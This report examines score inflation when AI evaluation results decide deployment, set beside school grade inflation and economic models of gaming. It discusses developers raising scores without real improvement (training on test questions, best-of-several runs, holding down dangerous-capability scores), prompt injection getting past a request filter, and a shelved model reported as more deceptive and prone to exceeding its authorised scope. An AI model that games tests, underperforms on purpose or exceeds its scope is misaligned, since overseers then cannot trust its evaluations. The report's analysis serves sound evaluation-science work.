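# Score inflation when evaluation results decide deployment, and whether norming to a fixed reference helps

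## What scores, cutoffs and norms are

Companies that build AI systems test them before release and score the results, such as the share of virology questions a model answers correctly or the share of dangerous requests it refuses. For a long time, researchers used such scores mainly to compare models. Some scores now help to decide whether a company releases a model, or how heavily it guards the model after release. The company then benefits from a better score, and it can often get one without changing the system in the way the score is meant to reflect. Score inflation occurs when scores rise by more than the ability or tendency they are meant to measure. Schools and examination boards have dealt with it for decades, but it is newer to AI developers.

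One honesty test developed for research has already become a condition for releasing models. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, March 2025) measures whether language models lie, as distinct from whether they are wrong. The test puts a model in a situation that rewards lying, asks it about the same matter in a neutral setting, and compares the two answers. In August, the *Risk Management Framework* of xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, required a model's dishonesty rate on MASK to be below 0.5 for release. xAI released Grok 4.1 in November. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 0.49 for the version that reasons before it answers and 0.46 for the version that does not, compared with 0.43 for the older Grok 4.

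Both versions passed, one of them barely. On MASK's 1,000 questions, a rate of 0.49 is about ten questions away from failure, which is less than the sampling error of about sixteen questions. Nothing in the card suggests that xAI tuned the result, but readers of the card, unlike readers of the original paper, have a reason to ask how the number came about.

### Construct, score, gate

The construct is the ability or tendency that testers want to measure, here honesty under pressure. The score is the number that a procedure returns, and it depends not only on the model but also on the questions, the grading rule and the harness (the software, prompts and tools through which the model takes the test). A setting can change the score without anyone intending it. While preparing the Grok 4.1 card, xAI found that its earlier cards had given refusal rates for English prompts alone, although the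 test also contained prompts in five other languages. The company warned that the corrected figures were not comparable with the old ones.

A cutoff is the value at which a decision changes, and a gate is the rule that ties the decision to the cutoff. Depending on whether the score is above or below the cutoff, the developer may deploy the system or must add certain safeguards. In this report, gaming means any action that moves a score without a matching change in the construct, whether or not the action breaks a rule.

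A gate can also fail without any gaming if its test measures the wrong construct, and no method of reporting scores, including norming, can fix that. xAI listed MASK under the risk of losing control of an AI system. A critique on the web forum LessWrong, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objected that the test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues harmful aims of its own. This objection would hold even if every MASK score were accurate. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) object more broadly that developers write fixed question sets into their deployment criteria although such tests reveal little about safety in real use.

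### Gates that reward high scores and gates that punish them

A minimum-score gate allows deployment when the score is high enough, so the developer has an incentive to raise the score. The MASK rule required a dishonesty rate below one half. This is equivalent to a minimum-score gate on honesty, defined as one minus the dishonesty rate, with a threshold of one half.

xAI had a second gate of this type, and it shows how much can depend on the conditions of the test. The company would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In the Grok 4.1 card, the filter that screens users' requests missed 3 percent of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When the testers added prompt injection, a way of wording input so as to slip past safeguards, the misses rose to 20 and 12 percent. The framework does not specify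 which condition counts. (The figures describe the filter alone, and the model behind it may refuse some of what gets through, so they do not prove that the system failed under attack.)

Cutoffs of this kind do sometimes stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain also said that the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not name. Neither account gives a number for the bar.

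A maximum-score gate, such as a dangerous-capability threshold, adds duties or blocks release when the score is too high. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as excerpted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), calls for robust safeguards before release once a model reaches the High level, and for safeguards during development once it reaches Critical. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert assessments together, it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model. It then slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on release day, 3 September 2026, confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold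 and listed new protections, including stricter isolation, encryption of stored copies and monitoring of everything the model does inside the company.

All of that costs time and money, and a lower result would have spared OpenAI at least some of it, so OpenAI had an incentive to score low. It reported the crossing anyway, so having the incentive doesn't prove that a developer acted on it. Still, a developer facing a maximum-score gate has little reason to work hard at elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability during a test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company policies and found that seven stated an intention to do this.

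A developer can face both incentives with the same model. Programming skill helps sell a model, but it also helps the model break into computers. The developer may therefore want the model to look strong at programming and weak at hacking.

### Level and order

A score's informativeness is how much it reveals about its construct. This depends on both the level of the score and the order of the systems. The level keeps its meaning if 80 percent today stands for the same ability as 80 percent did last year, and the order holds if the system with the higher score is still the better one.

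Systems' scores can change substantially with little change in their ranking. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo draws on a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image recognition systems. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the systems barely changed. ImageNet was a public research benchmark that didn't determine whether anyone could deploy a system, so this result can't show what happens when scores decide deployment.

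A deployment gate with a fixed cutoff uses only a system's score, not its rank, so a drop in scores can change the decision even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose the cutoff is 75 percent and a system scores 80 percent on the familiar test. On a fresh test, with a drop as large as ImageNet's, it would score between 66 and 69 percent and fail. If the ranking held, a researcher choosing between two designs would still pick the same one.

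Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford University, builds on this to distinguish two uses of benchmarks. A benchmark that guides research is a compass, which needs to point the right way but does little harm if its score level drifts. A benchmark that establishes readiness for use is a certificate, so its score level has to be meaningful. Evaluation theory has called these uses formative and summative since 1967. A team that misreads its compass wastes a training run, but when a certificate is wrong, users who had no part in the testing bear the consequences. In Koyejo's account, regulators have the hardest job, because they often can't try a system before deciding and they face developers who optimise against whatever bar the rule contains.

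He argues that the problem arises when people take a number produced for one use and apply it to another without the evidence that the new use requires. MASK fits this description closely. Its main findings were comparative (larger models were more accurate but no more honest), and xAI then treated its scores as absolute levels.

Rankings of systems are more robust than their absolute scores, but they can also become unreliable. According to Koyejo, this happens when some developers train toward the test more than others, when some systems earn points without doing the task, or when a test saturates, meaning that most systems score near the top and the test no longer separates them. He cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues, which found that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models.

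A seemingly innocent grading change has since made new MASK scores hard to compare with older ones. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, already used a modified version of the test. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which the company issued in August 2026 under its newer name, SpaceXAI, uses a regraded version that no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.6 has a dishonesty rate of 1.90 percent on that version, while Grok 4.1 had a rate of 49 percent nine months earlier. The new rule seems reasonable, since playing a role isn't lying, but readers can't tell how much of the drop comes from greater honesty and how much from the grading. Scores within the new version can still be compared. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67 percent, so on this measure the newer model lies somewhat more often.

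Equating repairs such a break by placing different versions of a test on one scale, usually through shared questions or shared test takers. If the company had regraded Grok 4.1's old answers by the new rule and published the result, Grok 4.1 could have served as an anchor, a fixed point that sets the scale.

### One score read three ways

A raw score, such as the honesty score of 0.51 for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, means little without something to compare it with.

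A score is criterion-referenced when it is read against a stated standard of performance, as in a driving test. If the standard is "above 0.50", a model that scores above 0.50 passes regardless of how other models scored.

Cohort norming reports where a score ranks among the scores of those tested at the same time, as grading on a curve does. For example, the Grok 4.1 card lists three results together, and 0.51 is the lowest. Three results are too few for a percentile, but the principle is the same with three hundred.

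The example of fixed-reference norming here has to be an invented one. Suppose an evaluator tested forty models in March 2025, stored the results and never changed the list. If 18 of the forty scored below Grok 4.1's score of 0.51, Grok 4.1 is at the 45th percentile of that group, and any later model with the same score will be too.

The three readings diverge over time. Suppose a new model also scores 0.51 in 2027, when most of its competitors score above 0.80. It still passes the criterion and is still at the 45th percentile of the 2025 list, but it is close to the bottom of its own cohort.

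Developers already use rough forms of norming. The Grok 4.1 card compares the model with human experts on several biology tests. The model scored 0.61 on troubleshooting virology experiments, where the experts averaged 0.22, and 0.34 on reading scientific figures, where they averaged 0.77. A group average shows whether a model scored above or below it, but without the spread of the experts' scores, nobody can work out where the model would rank among them. xAI cautions that the baselines probably understate what experts with experience of the particular question could do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, describes another form of norming, the relative capability assessment. In this, a developer checks whether a new model scores consistently lower, for example on biology tests, than a model it has already judged safe to release. The model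 used for comparison is a reference group of one, and the reference stays fixed only as long as the developer keeps using that model.

### Who sets the gates

Cutoffs are mostly set by the developers themselves. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies on severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR had listed twelve published policies, nine with capability thresholds and nine with conditions for halting deployment. Few of the thresholds are numerical. METR notes that xAI and the coding company Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, while Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its policy as more flexible. In most of these policies, then, test scores inform a judgement about whether the model has crossed a threshold that the company defined in words.

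Lawmakers have begun to require such policies. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how they define and assess the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities. In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice under the AI Act commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices correspond to both the California law and the EU code.

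These are duties to evaluate and to have a threshold, but neither text sets a score that a model must reach or stay under. The developer chooses the test and the cutoff, and can change them.

xAI did. xAI (2025) kept both numeric cutoffs when it reissued its policy in December 2025 as a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, the version written to comply with the California law. xAI (2026), effective from 30 June, still makes a finding of acceptable risk a precondition for public release, but the numbers are gone and the final decision rests on an overall judgement of the evidence. When the Grok 4.6 card followed in August, it placed the model below the framework's safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge, with a score of 67.4 percent on the virology test. The framework contains no figure against which an outsider could check that claim.

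Publishing a number invites gaming, but it also lets others check whether the developer kept to it. A law that binds developers to their own frameworks probably encourages them to rely on judgement instead, because a missed number is easier to prove than a failure to follow a commitment based on judgement, which can seldom be shown. We don't know whether this influenced xAI, since its new framework gives no reason for the change.

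## How a cutoff inflates scores and what information is lost

When a cutoff is public, students, job applicants and companies with a model to release know how many points they lack. Some will find ways to gain those points without improving the ability the test measures. This makes scores less informative, and the loss depends more on how unevenly the gains are spread among candidates than on how large they are.

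### Five candidates and one cutoff

Suppose five candidates have true abilities of 50, 60, 66, 72 and 80, and anyone who scores 70 or more passes. If nobody games the test, scores equal abilities and the top two pass. If each candidate instead gains 10 points without gaining ability, for example by memorising likely questions, the scores become 60, 70, 76, 82 and 90, and four pass. The order of the candidates has not changed, and an examiner who knows about the 10 points can easily correct the two mistaken passes by subtracting 10 from every score or raising the cutoff to 80.

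Uneven gains do more damage than equal gains, even when they are smaller. Suppose preparation adds 0, 15, 2, 0 and 5 points, so that the scores are 50, 75, 68, 72 and 85. The candidate with ability 60 passes while the candidate with ability 66 fails. If the examiner subtracts the average gain of 4.4 points from every score, the candidate with ability 60 still passes, with 70.6, and the candidate with ability 72, who gained nothing from preparation, drops to 67.6 and fails. No other uniform subtraction or change of cutoff works either, since any that passes a score of 72 also passes a score of 75. The examiner would have to know each candidate's own gain, but calculating it from the score requires knowing the ability that the test is meant to measure.

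Inflation can also destroy information without ranking a weaker candidate above a stronger one. One way is compression at the top, where scores pile up at the maximum. If preparation adds 30 points to everyone's score on a test marked out of 100, all candidates who would have scored 70 or more now score 100, and the test can't distinguish between them. Another is bunching at the cutoff, where scores just below the pass mark are raised to it. If the pass mark is 70 and a lenient examiner turns every score from 65 to 69 into a 70, other scores keep their meaning, but a 70 could now mean an original score anywhere from 65 to 70.

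| True ability | Common shift (all gain 10) | Compression (all gain 30, maximum 100) | Bunching (65 to 69 becomes 70) | Scrambled order (unequal gains) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 70 | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| 66 | 76 | 96 | 70 | 68 |
| 72 | 82 | 100 | 72 | 72 |
| 80 | 90 | 100 | 80 | 85 |
| Number who pass | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Three candidates pass under both bunching and the scrambled order, so the pass rate alone can't distinguish the two cases. Under bunching, the extra pass goes to the candidate who was closest to deserving it, while under the scrambled order it goes to a weaker candidate.

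A cutoff is almost enough by itself to produce bunching. Suppose each of the five candidates can raise its score by up to 10 points with some effort, but adds only the points it needs to pass. The candidates at 72 and 80 already pass, and the one at 50 can't reach 70, so all three do nothing. The candidates at 60 and 66 both rise to exactly 70. All five were equally able to game the score, but only these two had a reason to. They are now tied, though neither has overtaken anyone. The order can reverse only if candidates differ in how much they can gain.

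### Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) builds a general model on this difference between candidates. Each candidate has a natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were judging, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily they can go beyond it. Observers see only the result, which mixes the two. As the stakes rise, or as the test becomes easier to manipulate, the result reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

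The mechanism is easiest to follow in the linear version used by Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*. Write η for the natural action, γ for gaming ability and x for the score. The observer rewards each additional point at a rate β, which stands for the stakes, and m stands for how manipulable the test is for everyone. Pushing the score above its natural level costs the candidate

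(x − η)² / (2mγ),

so the cost grows with the square of the distance, and it grows more slowly for a candidate with high gaming ability. Candidates keep pushing until one more point costs as much as it brings. This gives

x = η + mβγ.

The last term is the inflation in the candidate's score. If γ were the same for everyone, all scores would rise by one constant, as in the case of the 10 points, and the observer could subtract it. If γ varies, so do the gains, and a higher β multiplies the differences between them. When gaming ability is unrelated to the natural action, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the natural action is

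Var(η) / (Var(η) + m²β²Var(γ)),

which falls as β rises. The average of γ doesn't appear in this fraction. However much inflation there is, only its unevenness costs the observer information.

The same happens with the five candidates. In the uneven case, doubling the stakes doubles the gains to 0, 30, 4, 0 and 10, so the scores become 50, 90, 70, 72 and 90. The candidate with ability 60 now has the same score as the candidate with ability 80. The slope from a regression of ability on score estimates how much ability an extra point of score indicates. It is 0.78 before the doubling and 0.45 after it. If every candidate had gained 10 points before the doubling and 20 after it, the slope would have stayed at 1.

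This result depends on several assumptions. Observers understand the incentives and draw correct inferences, so the result doesn't require anyone to be naive. They can't see a candidate's gaming ability. Gaming neither improves the candidate nor produces anything else useful to the observer. The reward also rises smoothly with the score, whereas at a gate one point can decide the whole reward or make no difference. The pressure at a gate therefore falls mainly on candidates near the cutoff, while in the model it falls on all of them.

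Gaming doesn't always lose information, even when everybody does it. In signalling models that go back to Spence (1973), abler candidates find it easier to raise their scores. Everyone inflates and the ablest inflate most, so the ranking is preserved and a rational observer can infer ability from each score. The information loss that Frankel and Kartik describe arises only if the capacity to game is partly independent of ability, so whether it occurs at a real cutoff is an empirical question.

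They advise relying on manipulable data less than the data seem to justify. In one of their examples, an observer who ignores gaming would give the score a weight of 1, while one who keeps re-estimating as candidates respond would settle at 0.7. Committing in advance to a lower weight, such as 0.6, leads to more accurate decisions, because candidates game less and the score becomes better evidence. By this reasoning, a sharp cutoff is a poor design because it puts the greatest possible weight on the few points around the line.

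Frankel and Kartik also found that showing candidates' actions to more observers can make those actions less informative to the observers who already relied on them. If this carries over to AI, a benchmark that researchers have found useful could become less useful to them once deployment depends on it.

Evidence from Brazil goes against the main prediction. *Stakes and Signals*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, compares similar students who took the same standardised test with different stakes. For some it was a low-stakes exam used to hold schools accountable, and for others it decided admission to the country's top universities. The gap between richer and poorer students was wider on the high-stakes exam, which fits the idea that wealthy students pay for test preparation. But the high-stakes scores were more informative about how students later did at college.

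This result suggests that the assumptions behind the mathematics can fail in an ordinary exam, though it doesn't refute the mathematics itself. Preparation may teach something that helps at college, or the students who prepare well may be the ones who study well later. Some students may also not have tried very hard on a test that meant nothing to them, in which case the low-stakes score was the worse measure. Higher stakes encourage both effort and gaming, and which effect is larger probably varies from test to test.

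### Why schools inflate grades

Grades are a natural place to look for score inflation because schools issue them and benefit when their graduates do well. But employers know this, and if they all discount inflated grades, it isn't obvious why a school would inflate them.

Chan, Li and Suen (2005), in *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation*, argue that schools can inflate grades because employers see how many As a school gives but not how many good students it has. In their model, the share of good students changes from year to year. When the share is high, the school honestly gives many As. When it is low, the school can give few As, or it can give just as many as in a good year, with some going to mediocre students. Employers who see many As can't tell which kind of year it was, so they pay every A student a wage between what a good student and a partly mediocre group would deserve.

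The school doesn't inflate without limit, since it cares more about its good students than about its mediocre ones. (The authors have alumni donations and reputation in mind.) Each inflated A helps a mediocre student and lowers the pay of the good ones. In equilibrium the school inflates in a fraction of unfavourable years equal to

p = [π / (1 − π)] × [φF / φU] × [1 / (R − 1)],

or in all of them if this comes to more than 1. Here π is the probability of a favourable year, φF and φU are the shares of good students in favourable and unfavourable years, and R is the weight the school puts on the wages of good students compared with those of mediocre ones.

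Suppose 60 percent of students are good in a favourable year and 30 percent in an unfavourable one, one year in four is favourable, and R is 3. The school then inflates grades in one unfavourable year out of three. A year with many As is equally likely to be favourable or inflated, and in an inflated year half of the As go to mediocre students. A student with an A in a year with many As therefore has a 75 percent chance of being good, and employers pay accordingly. If favourable years were as common as unfavourable ones, the school would inflate in every unfavourable year. Schools are most tempted to inflate when employers are most likely to believe the grades, which is how Chan and colleagues explain why elite universities might inflate more.

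Grade inflation hurts the school itself. In unfavourable years, when the school inflates only some of the time, it does no better than it would by grading honestly, because employers have already adjusted. In favourable years, its deserving A students earn less than they should. The school would be better off if it could commit to honest grades, but it can't. Inflation can also spread between schools when their student quality is correlated. Employers then use one school's grades to interpret another's, so easy grades at one make easy grades at the other more believable.

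Chan and colleagues suggest that a school inflates grades less when employers have some chance of detecting a mediocre student with an A and the school suffers for it. Competence is usually easier to check in physics than in sociology, and they think this may be why studies often find more inflation in the social sciences and humanities.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz have a different explanation, which Chan and colleagues summarise and criticise. It depends on how quickly jobs improve with ability. Suppose employers give a job worth 0 to a student they know to be weak, one worth 10 to a student they know to be strong, and one worth 8 to a student who is equally likely to be either. With honest grades, one weak and one strong student get jobs worth 10 in total. If the school gives both the same grade, the total is 16. A school gains by hiding the difference whenever job value rises more slowly as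 expected ability increases, as it does here. Chan and colleagues object that this explains compressed grades better than inflated ones, because a school could hide the difference just as well by giving everyone a C.

In terms of the five-candidate example, Ostrovsky and Schwarz explain compression, while Popov and Bernhardt (2010), in *University Competition, Grading Standards and Grade Inflation*, explain something closer to a scrambled order. In their model, each university sets the lowest ability that earns an A so as to maximise its graduates' wages. A marginal student at a top university benefits from sharing a grade with excellent students, because firms can't tell them apart. Under fairly weak conditions, the top university therefore sets a lower bar, and its weakest A student is less able than the weakest A student elsewhere. If graduates also differ in social skills, maximising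 total output would require the top university to set the higher bar. Average grades at Harvard rose from 2.70 in 1960 to 3.41 in 2000 on a four-point scale. Over the same period, the paper's table shows an average rise of 0.76 at eight leading universities and 0.59 at lower-ranked ones, though it includes only three of the latter. The table shows no sign of a faster rise at the top after 1980, and none of these figures separates softer grading from better students.

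Boleslavsky and Cotton argue that letting schools inflate grades can help employers despite the lost information. They agree that inflation is harmful if the quality of schools stays fixed. But when grades become less reliable, employers pay more attention to where a graduate studied, which gives schools a reason to invest in teaching to improve their reputation. In their model, schools invest more when they are free to inflate grades than under a ban, and students may work harder as a result. Graduates' ability can rise enough to outweigh the noise in grades, making employers more likely to hire a capable graduate than they would be with honest grades.

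The argument depends on a chain of responses that Boleslavsky and Cotton model but don't measure. Some related measurements point the other way. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) followed high school students in Los Angeles and Maryland. Students whose teachers graded more generously on average had lower test scores later, were less likely to finish school or enrol in college, and earned less. But when teachers were generous specifically about passing students, fewer students repeated a year and more graduated, with little change in the long run. The study compares teachers rather than whole schools competing for reputation, so it doesn't test the Boleslavsky and Cotton model directly, but it does make it harder to assume that softer grades don't affect effort.

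*The Distributional and Long-Term Effects of Grade Inflation* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft of the same research, reports that the average grade in Los Angeles high schools rose from 2.21 to 2.49 over ten years. It rose by 0.41 among students with roughly average scores on the state test, but by only 0.17 among those far above the average. Grades were therefore compressed, with the gap between average and outstanding students shrinking by about a quarter of a grade point. The paper does not attribute the whole rise to inflation. It compares students with others in the same year, so if all students had improved over the decade, grades would have risen at the same relative test score even with unchanged standards.

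### Pass marks in New York

Unlike most grades, scores on New York's Regents Examinations, which high school students must pass to graduate, had two cutoffs that could decide a student's future. Students who scored at least 65 out of 100 in each of five core subjects earned a Regents diploma. Those who started high school before autumn 2005 could earn a lesser diploma with a score of 55. For most of the period that *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) covers, teachers at the student's own school marked the exams.

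Dee and colleagues had about 1.6 million core exams taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010, but no independent marks to compare them with, so they estimated inflation from the distribution of scores. They counted how many exams received each score, fitted a smooth curve to the counts while leaving out scores around the pass marks of 55 and 65, and then compared the curve with the actual counts near those marks. Fewer exams than the curve predicted had scores just below the marks, and more had scores at or just above them. The shortfall and the surplus were of similar size. From these differences, they estimated that teachers had inflated about 44 percent of the scores that would otherwise have been just short of a pass mark, and about 6 percent of all exams.

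Students could hardly have produced this pattern themselves, because only the graders had the charts that converted raw points into final scores. The researchers also used only each student's first attempt in a subject, because students who kept trying until they passed would have created some bunching without any help from teachers. Including the repeat attempts made little difference.

A rule meant to make grading more accurate contributed to the inflation. Schools had to have different teachers mark mathematics and science exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64. This gave teachers a chance to look for the points a student needed to pass. Even honest remarking would have raised the pass rate, because the rule applied only to papers just below the passing mark and not to those that landed just above it by luck.

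Two reforms tested the explanation. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop regrading exams that fell just short, and manipulation dropped by about 80 percent. In 2012 it moved grading to a few central sites, where teachers from other schools graded the exams, and the bunching disappeared. A change in students' ability is unlikely to have followed the same timetable. Because the second reform came on top of the first, these figures don't show how much central grading would have achieved alone.

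Dee and colleagues think that most teachers inflated scores to spare students the consequences of failing. They report that pressure on schools to show good results explained neither the practice nor the differences between schools. An inflated pass raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it lowered the chance of completing the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because students who would have repeated the introductory material moved on without having learnt it.

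Inflation in New York mainly caused bunching, though it also scrambled the order of some scores close to the cutoff. On the English exam, one extra point on an essay usually moved the final score by about four points, so a student at 63 could jump to 67 and overtake someone with an honest 66. Teachers inflated about a quarter of the scores just below the cutoff at some schools and nearly 60 percent at others, so two students with equally good papers didn't have equal chances of reaching it. Scores far from the cutoffs kept their meaning, as far as this method can detect. If teachers had raised every score by the same amount, the curve would have shifted to the right but stayed just as smooth, and the researchers could not have distinguished the shift from a rise in ability.

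### Georgia's B average

In 1993, Georgia introduced the HOPE scholarship, which used high school grades as a cutoff. Rubenstein's *Helping Outstanding Pupils Educationally* describes how it covered tuition, fees and books at any public college in the state for students who finished high school with at least a B average. Students had to maintain a B average in college to keep it. A teacher who marked a student up from a C to a B could save a family thousands of dollars. The share of graduates who qualified rose from below half in 1993 to nearly 60 percent in 1999.

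*An evaluation of Georgia's HOPE Scholarship Program* (1998) concluded that teachers had not become more lenient. The scholarship holders of later years looked better prepared on measures that teachers didn't control. Their scores on the SAT, the national college admission test, were 35 points higher, and the share who needed remedial teaching at college fell from 19.9 percent in 1994 to 14.9 percent in 1997. The evaluators reasoned that if students were winning the scholarship through inflated grades, SAT scores should not have risen. They also found that grades had been rising before the scholarship existed. Between 1987 and 1992, the share of Georgia's SAT takers who reported a B average or better grew from 76 to 81.8 percent.

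This is reasonable evidence that achievement rose. It is weaker evidence against score inflation, which would mean that grades rose faster than achievement. The evaluators also pointed out that students with higher grades had higher SAT scores, but that would be true even if teachers had added half a grade to everyone, just as adding 10 points to each of the five candidates doesn't change their order. A better test would compare the grades of students with the same SAT score before and after 1993. The earlier rise in grades makes it less likely that the scholarship caused the later one, but it doesn't show that either rise was free of inflation.

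Part of the inflation in Georgia came from the formula for calculating averages rather than from lenient teachers. According to *HOPE*, a 2007 bulletin from the Governor's Office of Student Achievement, the old formula counted only a student's best 16 courses and, for repeated courses, only the highest grade. The state's finance commission found that leaving out failed grades had inflated the averages, and that students were qualifying with averages below 2.0, a C, as calculated by the state university system. Schools also used different grading scales, so the same average didn't represent the same work everywhere. The state changed the rule so that all grades counted.

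The old formula raised the scores of students who had failed and repeated several courses more than those of students who had passed every course at the first attempt. Even without cheating, it changed scores by different amounts for different students, for reasons unrelated to ability.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The comparison is closest where the people who produce a score also care about the result. New York's teachers marked the exams of students at their own schools, and the bunching disappeared when graders from outside the school took over. Chan and colleagues expected similar problems with auditors who depend on the companies they audit, and with magazines that review their advertisers' products. An AI developer that tests its own model and publishes the result has a larger stake in the score than a teacher does, because it built the model and intends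 to sell it. The developer often chooses the test and the cutoff as well.

A developer can also retrain the model in response to the test, which may or may not improve the ability the test is meant to measure. A teacher grading a Regents exam could find an extra point in a finished essay but couldn't change the student's ability. Practice on tasks that resemble a test may produce real skill, so the assumption that gaming is pure waste fits AI no better than it fits Brazilian exams. An outsider who sees only the score can't tell how much skill the practice produced.

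The motives also differ, because teachers in New York had little to gain for themselves from manipulating scores, while a developer whose model must pass a cutoff may have a lot of money at stake. Still, the 44 percent isn't a minimum estimate for AI, because teachers could alter a mark with little risk of discovery, while a large developer has employees who may talk and competitors who may rerun its tests.

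Repeated testing has no close counterpart in schools. Students who fail an exam can study and come back knowing more, so a higher score at the second attempt may be deserved. A model whose parameters stay the same learns nothing between tests. If its score goes up, the cause is luck or a change in the test conditions, such as a new harness. (A better harness may of course bring out ability that the first test missed.)

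A model can pass a cutoff by luck alone. Suppose a model's true dishonesty rate is 0.51 on a test of 1,000 questions, just above the limit of 0.50 that xAI formerly set for MASK. In a single run on freshly drawn questions, it has about a one-in-four chance of scoring below the limit. With five such runs, the chance that at least one passes is more than three in four. Even without intending to deceive, a developer that reports its best run would be doing what Georgia's formula did when it counted only the highest grade, and one that reruns the test after a failure but never after a pass would be following New York's rule on remarking.

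Repeated testing helps honest examiners more in AI than in schools. An outside evaluator can run the same model a hundred times and average the results, or give it new questions under the same conditions. This works less well with students, who get tired and remember the questions. Each run of a model starts afresh, as long as the developer hasn't changed the model or trained it on the test in the meantime.

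The method used to detect teachers' score manipulation won't transfer easily to AI models. Dee and colleagues needed well over a million exams to fit a smooth curve to the scores and find where they departed from it. Only a handful of models face any one deployment gate, and several come from the same company. Grok 4.1's dishonesty rate of 0.49 against a limit of 0.50 looks like the sort of score that clusters just inside a limit, but a single score can't establish a cluster, and an honest developer would occasionally get the same result.

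Students almost never want a low mark. The models of grade inflation and the evidence from New York and Georgia all concern people who want higher scores, so they bear on minimum-score gates. The mathematics of muddled information applies equally to maximum-score gates, because if developers hold scores down by different amounts, the order of their models becomes unreliable in the same way. But we can't learn from school grades how often a developer would do this or how it would go about it.

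## How developers can raise a score without improving the system

A developer that needs a higher score can change what the model learns before the test, the conditions under which it takes the test, or the results the public sees. Some of these methods break a rule, but most don't, and a few raise scores without anyone at the company intending it. Researchers have measured them almost entirely on public leaderboards and research benchmarks, where a good score brings customers and prestige but doesn't decide deployment. Only the findings on test recognition and OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra come from tests that companies ran before releasing a model.

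### Training on the test

The crudest method is to train a model on the test questions. This breaks a basic rule of machine learning, since a model that has memorised an answer doesn't need to be able to work it out. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *GAPERON*. Their French and English language models wrote well but had mediocre benchmark scores, so they trained some of them further on a mixture of ordinary data and test questions. The scores caught up with those of competing models, while the writing got moderately worse. Even when test questions made up 75 percent of the mixture, the models were only moderately ahead of comparable open ones. They also did well on benchmarks left out of the mixture, so the extra training may have taught them something about answering exam questions in general.

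Contamination, the presence of test questions in training data, can also happen by accident. Companies train on text from the web, which contains copies of many tests, and use automatic filters to select the better documents. Godey and colleagues found that such filters tend to rate leaked test questions very highly, so a company trying to improve its data can unintentionally increase the share of test questions in it. Deliberate or not, contamination raises scores. It also distorts the ranking of models, because some companies' data contain more of the test than others'. Outsiders can't inspect the data behind closed models to check for it.

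Access to the questions is enough to raise doubts about a developer's score. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recounts that OpenAI paid for Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. The two organizations kept their partnership secret until then, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The paper doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise, but outsiders had no way to check.

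Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark*, calculated how much of a test a developer would have to train on to bring a given model to the top of a leaderboard. They used published scores on two collections of tasks, MMLU (57 subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks). They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100 percent and changes nothing else.

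If the leaderboard ranks models by average score, the developer should start with the tasks where its model has most to gain. It needs the smallest number k of tasks for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m × Δ.

Here G₁ is the largest gain available on any task, G₂ is the next largest and so on, m is the number of tasks, and Δ is the distance between the model's average and the leader's. Suppose a model is 10 points behind on MMLU, which has 57 subjects. It needs 57 × 10 = 570 extra points. If it scores 40 percent in each of its ten weakest subjects, raising those scores to 100 percent would add 600 points, which is enough. The same calculation works for a gate that requires a minimum average, with the cutoff in place of the leader's score.

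Other ways of combining task scores can make rigging harder. Under the average win rate, a model earns credit on each task for the share of models it matches or beats, so raising its score from 40 to 100 percent earns no more credit than raising it just above the best competitor's. Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as each competitor on at least half of the tasks. The table shows how many tasks the median model would have to train on to reach first place.

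| How the leaderboard combines scores | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
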